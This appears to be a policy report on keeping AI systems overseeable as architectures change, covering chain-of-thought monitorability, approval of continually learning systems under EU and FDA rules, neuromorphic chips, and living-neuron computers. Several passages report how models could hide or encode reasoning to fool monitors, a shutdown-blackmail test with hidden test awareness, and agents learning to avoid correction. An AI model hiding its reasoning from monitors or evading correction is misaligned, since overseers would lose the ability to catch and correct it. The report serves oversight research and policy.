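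A new architecture might also do little harm at first but make hidden reasoning improve faster with each new model. The evidence would then become clear only after the company had built several generations of models on that design. Supporters of the gate reasonably reply that it is easier to get a design withdrawn when there is evidence against it than to forbid it on suspicion.

Rules could combine the two approaches by requiring a laboratory that greatly increases depth to show, first on small models and then on the finished one, that monitors still work. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind argued for a similar burden of proof in September 2026. According to Davies and Bearman, they want developers to show that any departure from written reasoning doesn't reduce monitorability, and would consider regulation to preserve transparent architectures. Under the combined rule, the laboratory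 would have to provide its evidence before relying on the prototype, and regulators wouldn't have to prove that the prototype was dangerous.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Evidence | Checker | Effect on the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum norms | Design decisions | Prefer readable designs, all else equal | Monitorability scores | None | The laboratory weighs the disadvantage and decides |
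| Redwood Research scheme | Ability close to the best public models | Report depth and evidence; publish a policy | Depth figures and experiments | Outside experts | Probably a review, but no power to stop it |
| Davies and Bearman indicators | Each release, or each quarter | Disclose five indicators | Tests chosen by the developer | Qualified outsiders with access | Possibly nothing until release |
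| Cap on depth | A design above the limit | Don't train it | A calculation from the design | Not settled | Forbidden if above the cap |
| Conditional gate | A finished model, before internal use | Show that monitors catch sabotage | Attempts to evade a monitor | Not settled | Allowed only if monitors still work |

### Whether written reasoning deserves the protection

All these proposals except the gate assume that written reasoning will remain useful to overseers, but critics point out that models leave important things out of it. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused on ethical grounds and wrote nothing about possibly being tested. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that a tool for translating the model's internal numbers into English found signs that it regarded the scenario as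 artificial. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found awareness of testing in more than 5% of cases, while the written reasoning mostly showed almost none. The tool can also make mistakes, because its training rewarded any description that let a second program reconstruct the numbers, whether or not the description was true.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Korbak (2025) argued that critics overstate the problem by studying tasks that models can do without writing anything down. He cited research from METR and Google DeepMind in which written reasoning became more faithful as tasks got harder. The blackmail result fits his argument, since suspecting a test takes little reasoning. Even incomplete reasoning helps, since OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far worse when they saw only actions and final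 outputs than when they read the chain of thought.

But Korbak's argument works only for tasks that are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. A deeper model can do harder tasks without writing, so the critics' objection gets stronger as depth increases. That is a reason to watch depth, but written reasoning is still worth checking while models depend on it.

Monitorability scores can also be too high or too low, according to *A concrete roadmap towards safety cases*. A model might score well while encoding its real reasoning in innocent-looking text. Another might score badly because it invents reasons for easy answers, even though it would have to write out any plan complicated enough to cause a catastrophe. Davies and Bearman propose testing for encoded reasoning, which helps with the first problem. The second suggests that rules should test whether a model needs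 text to plan something dangerous, as well as whether it explains every answer honestly.

Another objection is that readable reasoning could disappear within a few years, whatever regulators do. Korbak and colleagues called it fragile. In his talk, Korbak warned that most policies to protect it involve complicated trade-offs. The only step he recommended with confidence was measuring monitorability and using the results in decisions about training and release. This caution makes sense for permanent bans, but reporting takes little effort and would show when monitoring was starting to fail. A stricter rule could expire when other tools became equally good, as the Frontier Model Forum envisages for its norm, provided someone other than the developer decided when that had happened.

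### Commitments and bills since September 2026

OpenAI released Astra despite the publicity about it, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. They also find some movement towards outside access. In October, Anthropic wrote that it would "generally seek" to share information about architectures with outside evaluators when it was "highly relevant" to assessing risk, but warned that such information could easily leak. Google DeepMind has stated that it may let outsiders see raw reasoning if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. In both cases, the company decides when access is justified.

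On 9 September, within days of Astra's release, Democratic US senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI what it had done to assess how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight and records of its agents' reasoning. He argued that the episode showed the need for mandatory independent audits, which his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require.

Other proposals could protect readable reasoning indirectly. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints an explanation by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, of a draft bill the company had shared with congressional offices. Under the bill, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards. If a company relied on monitoring to contain a model with dangerous abilities,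 its safeguards might become inadequate if the model's reasoning became less readable. But the government would have to show this in court, for a model that already existed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on how well people can look inside a model (Amodei, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals for legislation, which include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. Such an assessment could cover the invented prototype before the laboratory trained it. The list doesn't include a specific duty to keep reasoning readable, so regulators would need to add opaque serial depth to the assessments. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and permanently outlaw "superintelligent"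 AI, but their ban depends on how powerful a system is, not on whether people can read its reasoning.

US legislation on AI had largely stalled at the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

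## How can a system that keeps learning be approved?

A test result describes only the version of the system that was tested. If the system keeps learning after release, the result gradually stops describing the version people use.

Goemans and colleagues describe two ways in which a model that was safe when tested could become unsafe. Malicious users could deliberately feed it harmful data, or the model could accidentally lose its safety training while learning something else. Accidental loss is plausible because a neural network spreads its knowledge across its weights, so training it on something new overwrites some of what it knew. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models. A developer who has trained a model to refuse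 requests for help with weapons can't assume that it will still refuse them after a year of learning about other things.

Forgetting is also the main reason large language models are still mostly frozen. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues still called the current generation of models largely static.

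### Weights, memory and code

Learning can change a system's weights, its lasting memory or its code, and some of these changes are much easier to inspect than others.

Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied weight updates in a factory model, using five years of Bosch maintenance data on 25 product configurations. When engineers update a model for a new configuration, it can get worse at the older ones, which are still in production. Keeping all the old sensor data and retraining from scratch is often impractical. Continual learning methods predicted better than ordinary fine-tuning and the other alternatives, and cost-related measures were more than 40% lower. This case is easy to oversee because the model does one job and engineers can check it on each configuration after an update, as long as they keep some old data for testing.

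Google's Hope, a prototype from late 2025 that builds on the Titans design, changes its memory as it works. Some parts adjust quickly to the text being processed, others hold more stable patterns, and the deep layers stay mostly fixed. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports Google's finding that Hope beat a standard transformer at predicting text and at common-sense reasoning. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect, said the results didn't solve the problem of forgetting. Hope's memory is also hard to inspect because it consists of weights, whereas a person can read the written notes an assistant saves and delete a bad one.

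Changes to code are the easiest to record. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes AI agents for credit decisions that improve themselves by changing only their harness, the software around a frozen language model. Each proposed change must pass a gate before the agents can use it. The gate writes every acceptance and rejection to a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and the developers verified 90 of these logs. This is good evidence that the record-keeping works, but it doesn't show that the gate rejects harmful changes.

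### What EU law allows

The AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that keep learning. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the high-risk rules, after any "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes. It also lists a new software architecture as a change that may affect compliance. So a system could keep learning as planned without a new assessment, but an unplanned switch to a very different architecture might require one.

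*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a program that ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs. The employer regularly retrains it on the last twelve months of applications, and its performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the provider assessed that possibility at the start and set limits, the retrained program is legally the same system. If the provider didn't, and the shift affects compliance, the program could count as a new system, and the employer would take on the provider's duties because it made the change. It isn't clear how large a shift would make it a new system, and in June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on this.

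Article 15(4) of the Act also requires providers to guard against feedback loops. Suppose the hiring program wrongly gives low scores to people who have taken career breaks. The employer hires few of them, so the next year's data contain few examples of such people doing well, and the program learns to score them even lower. Each retraining may look routine, and the program may seem more accurate when the employer tests it on past hiring decisions.

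After approval, the provider has to keep monitoring the system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that this monitoring should reveal when the system has changed so much that the law treats it as a new one. But a planned change to one system can cause problems in another. In a second example from CERRE, a hospital uses one program to estimate the risk of surgery and another to decide, based on that estimate, how sensitive a patient's alarms should be. The first provider recalibrates its program as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Because the risk scores now mean something slightly different, the alarm program may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

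It can be hard to say what "the system" includes when an agent saves notes, adds tools or rewrites instructions while it works. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that nobody can measure whether the approved system has substantially changed unless the provider defines which parts of the running agent belong to it. The provider should also document whether the agent keeps learning, whether this changes its behaviour, and how human corrections affect what it learns. A corrected agent might learn to avoid the mistake, but it might also learn to avoid situations in which people correct it.

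The high-risk rules don't start until December 2027, so nobody has yet had to rely on the exception for planned learning.

### The American plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Normally a manufacturer needs the agency's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again.

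FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain:

- A description of each planned change, how often changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get them. An FDA presentation sums this up as what the manufacturer intends the algorithm "to become as it learns".
- A protocol for making and testing the changes. It covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it on data it has never seen, and release the update. It also sets the results that the new version must achieve.
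- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and kept the six worked examples, according to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The most detailed example is a hypothetical intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, and the plan limits how far the monitor's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, may fall.

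The agency leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original monitor detects 95% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. The manufacturer can send a retrained version that detects 94% and gives far fewer false alarms straight to hospitals, provided the test was large enough to rule out a true detection rate below 93%. The manufacturer also updates the labelling, tells users about the change and keeps records.

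Each new version is always compared with the original device. If each version only had to stay within two points of the one before, five updates could take the monitor from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule.

The examples also show how narrow a plan is:

| Hypothetical device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within the limit | Predicting instability before it begins |
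| Skin lesion software | Running on more phones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | Using a heat-sensing camera |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube checker | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Also looking for collapsed lungs |

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can have it seized or go to court to stop its sale.

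One plan covers Apple's Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature, which uses pulse data from a watch to look for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Apart from the plan, the device Apple submitted was identical to one the FDA had already cleared, according to the consultancy Innolitics. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that the plan lists potential software changes to the algorithms and tests for each update. But the watch doesn't learn on the wearer's wrist. Apple trains, tunes and locks the updates before release, according to Innolitics, so the FDA in effect approved a series of locked models in advance.

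The FDA will consider plans for fully automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. Citeline cites a count, apparently from August 2024, of about three dozen authorised devices with plans of any kind. Some companies were cautious, partly because the agency recommends "a limited number" of changes without saying how many. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) makes a more serious criticism, that current guidance doesn't specify how to measure safety and effectiveness over time.

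### Why general-purpose systems fit badly

Advance approval stops working when a system could learn too many things to list. Suppose a company sells an office assistant that adjusts its weights every night using that day's conversations. In tests before release, the assistant was poor at finding security flaws in software, but after a cybersecurity firm uses it for six months, it becomes very good at this. The learning worked as intended, because the company wanted the assistant to get better at its customers' work. But the company couldn't have included this ability in a plan without listing almost everything a customer might do.

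An FDA-style plan must list a few specific changes and a test for each, and the system's intended use must stay the same. Under EU law, a changed high-risk system is compared with the version that passed its first assessment, but CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment. The EU's general-purpose rules do require providers of the most capable models, those in the systemic-risk category, to keep assessing risks as the model changes. That duty would cover the assistant if its underlying model were in that category, but it doesn't specify which nightly updates need a new test.

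The company could instead set conditions in advance that must hold however the assistant learns. For example, its score on a hacking test must stay below a certain level, it must still refuse certain requests, and an operator must still be able to stop it. *Update Opacity* (2026) argues that the AI Act's combination of advance requirements, monitoring after release, and new duties after a major change could work as a voluntary scheme for any AI system. This seems right for properties that people can test well. The hacking test would catch the assistant's new ability, but only because someone had already thought to test for it.

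### Limits, retests and rollback

The simplest way to keep the assistant close to what was tested is to restrict what can change. The company could freeze the weights and let the assistant learn only through written notes or logged changes to its harness. Overseers could then inspect everything it had learned. But a system with frozen weights can still gain abilities from the tools around it. Google's Big Sleep, for example, found a new security flaw with the help of tools built around its model. The company could instead let the weights change but slow the changes to some of them. IBM describes a DeepMind method that does this for weights that earlier tasks depend on. The method might also protect safety training, if engineers could identify the weights responsible for it.

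Retesting at intervals allows more learning, but users may get versions that haven't been tested. If a full set of safety tests takes two weeks and the assistant updates every night, it will have changed 14 times before the results arrive. The company could avoid this by letting a private copy learn, testing that copy, and only then giving it to users. Users would wait longer for improvements, but every version they used would have passed the tests. The delay seems worthwhile for systems that could do serious harm. *Beyond P-Values*, a paper on medical AI, suggests reviewing a system less often if it has proved stable and more often if it operates near a safety limit. That would also suit the assistant, provided a sudden jump in ability triggered an earlier review.

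Tests will miss some faults, so the company also needs a way to return the assistant to an earlier version. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will have a plan for doing this with their devices. For the assistant, this means regularly saving its weights as checkpoints and recording which data went into each update and which version took each action. Suppose a malicious user poisons the data in March and the company finds out in June. It can restore the February checkpoint, but customers lose everything the assistant has learned since. The company can recover the useful learning by repeating the training without the poisoned data, but only if it kept the rest, and companies often don't keep factory sensor data. Rollback also can't undo anything the assistant did in the meantime, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

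All of this gets harder when copies learn separately, because testing one copy reveals little about the others. The FDA allows a plan to include local changes, but the manufacturer must explain what local conditions justify them. In the ventilator example, only the hospitals concerned get the retrained version. Keeping separate versions is manageable for a few dozen hospitals, but much harder for an assistant with a million customers, each with their own weights. If each copy's weights took up 20 gigabytes, a year of nightly checkpoints would need about 7.3 terabytes per copy, or 7.3 million terabytes in total. The company would have to save only the differences between checkpoints, or save checkpoints less often.

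Nobody could fully test a million copies, but an evaluator could test a random sample. If a reliable test for a serious fault found it in none of 300 randomly chosen copies, the evaluator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the copies had it. That could still leave nearly 10,000 faulty copies, and copies with unusual users or data are the most likely to be dangerous. The company should therefore run a few quick automatic checks on every copy, and fully test the ones whose behaviour has changed most.

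Regulators would also need a way to act on some copies without banning them all. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that a system could lose its permission to operate at any time, for example after a serious incident or when it changes beyond its approved scope. A public log would show regulators, insurers and operators whether a certificate was still valid. If each copy had its own certificate, a regulator could suspend the cybersecurity firm's assistant and leave the others running. That works only if the copies run on the company's servers, because the company might never find out that a downloaded copy had changed.

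## Do brain-inspired chips and living neurons escape AI oversight?

Some brain-inspired chips can change their own connections while they work, so even the company that sold one may not know exactly what it has learned. Researchers have argued that current AI rules will miss brain-inspired chips altogether, and they are partly right about those that learn on the device. But the brain-inspired systems that handle language today were trained on ordinary processors, where regulators can measure the computation as usual. Computers made of living neurons can do very little, so the more pressing questions are what the cell donors agreed to and who reviews the experiments.

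### How a spiking network computes and learns

In a spiking network, each artificial neuron keeps a running total called its membrane potential. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which incoming spikes raise the total and it gradually leaks away between them. If the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends its own spike to the neurons downstream.

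Suppose the threshold is 1, the potential falls by 10% at every time step, and each incoming spike adds 0.4:

new potential = 0.9 × old potential + 0.4 (if a spike arrives)

If spikes arrive at three steps in a row, the potential goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084, and the neuron fires. If they arrive only once every five steps, so much leaks away between spikes that the potential never gets above 0.98, however long the spikes continue, and the neuron doesn't fire. Whether the neuron fires therefore depends on the timing of the spikes as well as their number.

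Many spiking networks learn by a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A connection gets stronger if a spike arrives through it just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if the spike arrives just after. The rule needs only information available at the connection, so a chip can apply it while in use. Ordinary training, by contrast, has to work backwards through all the layers.

On-chip learning hasn't produced a large language model. Pan and colleagues explain that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training because GPUs, which most developers use for training, work best when doing many fairly precise calculations in parallel. They built their own model by using Nvidia GPUs to convert Qwen3-4B, an ordinary transformer, into a 5-billion-parameter model whose internal values a neuromorphic chip could turn into spikes when the model runs.

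### The case that existing rules fail

In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that neuromorphic systems defeat three of the tools regulators rely on. They focus mainly on the compute threshold. A spiking system computes with sparse events rather than floating-point operations, so they think a capable one could stay below any limit counted in FLOP.

They also argue that inspecting a model's weights loses its value when the chip keeps changing them. Some chips store the changes in analogue circuits, which are hard to read out, freeze or reproduce. External tests lose value too, because tiny differences in the weights can change how the whole network behaves.

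Records of training data are the third tool. A device that learns from whatever its sensors pick up has no finished data set to document or check for bias, and the people its sensors capture may never have agreed to take part.

Kashif and colleagues' main evidence about compute comes from NorthPole, an IBM research chip that keeps a model's weights in memory next to its processing cores. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-parameter language model at 28,356 tokens per second while using 672 watts. NorthPole produced about 73 times as many tokens for the same energy as an Nvidia H100, a standard data centre GPU. They conclude that rules based on FLOP do not capture such gains.

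### What NorthPole shows

The compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 cover only training. The NorthPole gains that Kashif and colleagues report are for an already trained model, so they don't count toward the thresholds or help anyone avoid them. The paper also defines FLOPs as operations per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than the total computation used in training.

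NorthPole isn't a good example of uncountable computation either. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) give its speed in ordinary integer operations: a rack of 288 cards can do 115 quadrillion a second at 4-bit precision. To adapt an 8-billion-parameter model to NorthPole's lower precision, they retrained it on eight H100s for up to two weeks, which a regulator could count in the usual way.

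The comparison with the H100 also overstates NorthPole's advantage. The GPU ran in its fastest-response setting and handled one request at a time, while the NorthPole cards handled 28 at once. GPUs use energy much more efficiently when they process many requests together. NorthPole may well still have been more efficient, but probably by much less than 73 times.

SB 53 counts integer operations, so it could also cover a digital spiking chip that adds a whole-number weight whenever a spike arrives. The EU's thresholds are in floating-point operations and, read literally, might not cover a model trained entirely in integers, though the Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk. The objection to compute thresholds is strongest for analogue chips, where currents combine physically and there may be no separate operations to count.

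Two of the "binding laws" that Kashif and colleagues list weren't in force when their paper came out. President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed the same month when Parliament was prorogued. The US order had also counted integer operations.

Whether each objection holds depends on how the system learned:

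| Objection | NorthPole running a language model | SpikingBrain2.0 | A chip that learns in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can count the training compute | False: the training took place on ordinary processors | False: the training took place on ordinary processors | Mostly true of analogue chips; digital ones can count additions |
| The weights keep changing | False | False | True while learning is switched on |
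| Nobody has a record of the training data | False: the model's developer can keep one | False: the conversion used public data, and Qwen's developer can keep records of the rest | True unless the device stores what it learned from |

The last column matters most for small devices. Kashif and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles and health monitors that could check for heart problems using very little power. If such a monitor adjusted itself to its wearer for a year, its maker might be unable to reconstruct why it had missed an emergency. The AI Act's high-risk rules could still cover the monitor, whatever chip it used, and allow it to keep learning as planned. But the maker would struggle to provide the evidence, especially about data that the device used once and didn't keep.

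### How far these systems are from the frontier

Frontier AI rules target models that might help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. No neuromorphic system has acquired abilities like these through training on its own hardware. Pan and colleagues' model, converted from Qwen3-4B, keeps more than 95% of the original's average score on general benchmarks. That is a good result for a conversion, but Qwen3-4B is small, with less than 1% as many parameters as Z.ai's GLM-5.4.

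Most work on larger spiking models still happens on GPUs. *SpikingBrain* (2025), which covers the previous generation, describes a 76-billion-parameter model built on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. Pan and colleagues estimate from a chip simulation that a suitable neuromorphic chip running their model would need 46.5% less power than a comparable integer design at one clock speed. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes moving a language model onto Intel's neuromorphic processor as a work in progress. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) still calls it a challenge to run models with billions of parameters on sparse additions alone.

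A capable spiking model is therefore more likely to come from converting an existing model, and the EU's one-third rule for modified models probably wouldn't cover that, or a conversion to a looped model. Pan and colleagues used fewer than 7,000 GPU-hours in total to convert a text model and a version that also handles images. Even if the GPUs had run at their advertised peak of 312 trillion operations a second throughout, they would have performed under 8 × 10^21 FLOP. If training Qwen3-4B took at least 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's usual minimum for a general-purpose model, the conversion used less than a tenth of the original compute.

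Efficient chips could also make already-trained models more dangerous. DeBole and colleagues calculate that two racks could run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter model with downloadable weights. If running a model becomes much cheaper, users can afford more attempts at each problem, one of the post-release gains Goemans and colleagues warned about. Kashif and colleagues' worry about export controls also seems reasonable, since a chip rule based on raw speed might miss a chip that gets unusually good results from modest speed.

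### What regulators could measure instead

Kashif and colleagues want regulators to build on NeuroBench, a set of shared tests from a large group of universities and companies. They describe it as having a task layer that sets the problem, a model layer that allows both spiking networks and converted ordinary ones, and a platform layer that reports delay, power and energy for each chip. In *NeuroBench*, Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues (2023) instead divide it into one track that compares algorithms without regard to hardware and another that measures complete systems. This division seems more useful to a regulator because it separates what a network can do from how efficiently a particular chip runs it.

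The algorithm track measures a spiking network's work in synaptic operations, the calculations that happen when a signal crosses a connection. It counts plain additions separately from the multiply-and-add steps of ordinary networks. In one test, an ordinary network and a spiking network each learned 100 spoken words and then 100 more, ten at a time, from five examples each. The ordinary network averaged 89.3% accuracy over the sessions and the spiking one 75.3%. The spiking network needed only 365,000 additions per pass, but it made 200 passes over each recording, for a total of 73 million additions. The ordinary network made one pass, using about 8 million multiply-and-add steps.

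The spiking network did much better at predicting two monkeys' finger movements from recordings of their brains. For one monkey, it matched the ordinary network while using 276 additions, compared with the ordinary network's 3,836 multiply-and-add steps. A regulator therefore can't assume that a spiking network does less work than an ordinary one, but someone can usually count the operations on a digital chip.

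Yik and colleagues acknowledge that the count has limits. It leaves out the work of updating each neuron's potential, and they haven't yet defined it for analogue chips. It also covers only running a network, not training it. Extending it to training would bring it closer to the quantity lawmakers use in their thresholds.

Kashif and colleagues also propose that makers of chips for small devices publish the energy used per output on a standard task. They cite Intel's Loihi 2, which needs about 0.0025 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for a GPU of similar accuracy. This measure is useful to buyers, but doing the same harmless task with less energy doesn't make a chip safer or more dangerous. The result also depends on which hardware the maker counts. The 672-watt figure for NorthPole covers only the cards, and the server holding them uses an average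 of 615 watts when idle. Including the server would cut the tokens per unit of energy almost in half.

Their weight-change ratio is a better idea for oversight:

weight-change ratio = connections changed during a period ÷ total connections

Many neuromorphic chips can reportedly raise a one-bit flag whenever learning changes a connection, so a device could log the share of its connections that change each hour without revealing its weights. If a chip with a million connections normally changed 500 an hour, or 0.05%, and then changed 50,000 in one hour, the operator could switch off learning and retest it. The operator couldn't tell from the increase alone whether the device had adapted to a new environment or someone had tampered with it. A low share doesn't prove that the device is safe, because a few important connections can matter more than thousands of others, and small changes add up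 over a year. The measure would work best as an automatic trigger for retesting.

Kashif and colleagues suggest explaining what a spiking network is doing by studying its dynamics, including which patterns of activity it tends to settle into (its attractors), how its spikes synchronise, and how close it is to instability. For example, a tester could slightly disturb a robot arm's controller and see whether the controller's activity returned to its usual pattern. The largest disturbance it could recover from would be its safety margin. Engineers already analyse the stability of simpler control systems this way, so the method seems promising for robots and medical devices. But a stable network could still do the wrong thing, and the paper doesn't include a test on a real system.

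### From DishBrain to rented neurons

Computers made of living cells fit Kashif and colleagues' description better than NorthPole does, because they learn continuously and nobody can export their weights. The best-known experiment is DishBrain, which Cortical Labs published in 2022. In it, about 800,000 neurons learned to play a version of Pong. *Brain cells in an in vitro dish as an information processing device* (Kagan, 2023) describes the set-up, which used neurons grown from human stem cells or taken from mice. Electrodes signalled the ball's position by stimulating different places in the dish, and software turned the cells' activity into paddle movements. The cells received an orderly signal after a hit and a disordered one after a miss, a design based on a theory that brains act to make what they sense more predictable. The cultures hit the ball more often than the control groups did.

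People can now buy or rent computers that use living neurons. Jacobs's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* reports that Cortical Labs began shipping its first 115 commercial CL1 units in 2025, at about $35,000 each or $20,000 in a rack. The company also rents access over the internet, for $300 a week according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out brain organoids, small balls of lab-grown brain cells. Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons* reported that access cost $500 a month at launch and that the organoids lived about 100 days on average. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* later put the price at $1,000.

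The market is small. Cortical Labs says that about 40 labs, companies and individuals own a CL1 or pay for access to one, and that 4,000 more are waiting, according to a second-hand Turkish report in Yeni Akit (*Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*).

The systems' abilities are modest too. In early 2026 about 200,000 neurons played the 1993 game Doom, but Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* notes that they weren't very good at it. In November the Russian technology site CNews reported a later demonstration in which neurons steered a robot dog to a target on a simple map.

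Cortical Labs presented its strongest results in October, from a system called HIVE that links 15 CL1s. New Atlas' *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* reports that combining seven units raised accuracy at recognising symbols from about 80% to 99%. In a game of finding a target on a grid, the best single unit scored 40% of the maximum, a group of specialised units scored about 80%, and a learning program called a Deep Q Network scored 32%. These are the company's own preliminary results, and the program it chose for comparison is old and far from the best available. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as years or decades from challenging mainstream chips.

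It can also be hard to tell how much the neurons contribute. A group at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln uses the CL1 for reservoir computing. The cells turn incoming signals into complicated patterns of activity, and the researchers train only an outer layer to interpret the patterns. Yeni Akit reports that this cut the system's training time on the game Mario Kart from days to minutes. If that outer layer is ordinary software, an overseer can inspect it even though the cells remain opaque. The overseer could also replace the cells' signals with random ones and test the system again. If the score hardly changed, the neurons weren't contributing much.

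### The rules on living neurons

If a company used a CL1 to rank job applicants, the AI Act's high-risk rules would probably apply. The cells alone may not be "machine-based", but the complete product includes electrodes, a silicon chip and software. The compute thresholds wouldn't work for living cells, which don't perform floating-point operations. But a system that can barely play the video game Doom doesn't need the rules for frontier models. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which covers much of what customers do with these machines today.

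A commercial product of this kind would be difficult to certify. The neurons die within months, so the company would have to grow and train replacements, and a test of one culture is weak evidence about the next. Even the same culture can do well one day and badly another, a problem that New Atlas says HIVE is meant to reduce. The company also couldn't keep a full record of what the cells did, because the CL1 has 59 electrodes for 200,000 neurons, or one for about every 3,400. But nobody knows how to copy what a culture has learned into another dish, so a thief couldn't steal it over the internet as they could a model's weights.

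Rules on human tissue mostly protect the donor. Cortical Labs' neurons start as skin or blood cells from adults, which technicians turn into stem cells and then into brain cells. Researchers generally need the donor's consent to take these samples for research, and often an ethics committee's approval. These protections weaken once the cells are growing in a laboratory. Britain's Human Tissue Act 2004, for example, covers cells from a person's body but excludes material created outside the body. US federal rules on human research generally don't cover experiments on cells that researchers can't trace to a donor.

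A donor could therefore agree to "medical research" and never learn that neurons with their DNA were for rent. NUS Medicine (2026), whose scientists supervise growing the cells for the rack in Singapore, expects the work to help with drug discovery and neurological disease. In the same announcement, Cortical Labs' chief executive also lists humanoid robots, cybersecurity and fraud detection. Some donors would probably be happy with all these uses, but others might object, so a consent form should name computing and commercial rental.

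A university can require its own scientists to get ethics approval, but an individual customer of a commercial service may have no ethics committee to ask. Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud*, for example, offers to let developers run code on living neurons from a web browser, with no laboratory. The company could review unusual experiments itself, but it would be judging its own customers.

People disagree about how much there is to review. The title of the 2022 DishBrain paper said that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience", meaning that they responded adaptively to outside signals, not that they had feelings. Scientific American reported a continuing debate over whether brain organoids could become conscious, but no evidence that any had. The International Society for Stem Cell Research took a similar view in its 2021 guidelines, which didn't ask for specialised review of brain organoid research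 but told scientists to watch for ethical problems as the organoids became more complex.

In 2023 Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues, a group that included Kagan, called for "embedded ethics" in organoid intelligence, the field that tries to compute with lab-grown brain tissue. Ethicists and members of the public would work alongside the scientists and raise problems as they appear. This would suit a young field where nobody can list the problems in advance. But it depends on the scientists inviting the ethicists in, and it doesn't cover someone renting neurons from home. A rental company could extend it to customers by requiring outside review before they run much larger cultures, keep them alive much longer, or use new kinds of reward and punishment. The company already controls access to the cells, so it could enforce this condition without a new law.

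## Which forms of oversight work whatever the architecture?

Rules can govern AI without mentioning a specific technology. They can apply to companies that spend at least a certain amount, or to systems that can do certain dangerous things. They can require a developer to argue that its system is safe, let outsiders observe the developer's work, or make the developer pay for any harm. These approaches should all work better after a change of architecture than a rule about training compute would, but each still assumes something about the systems or companies it covers.

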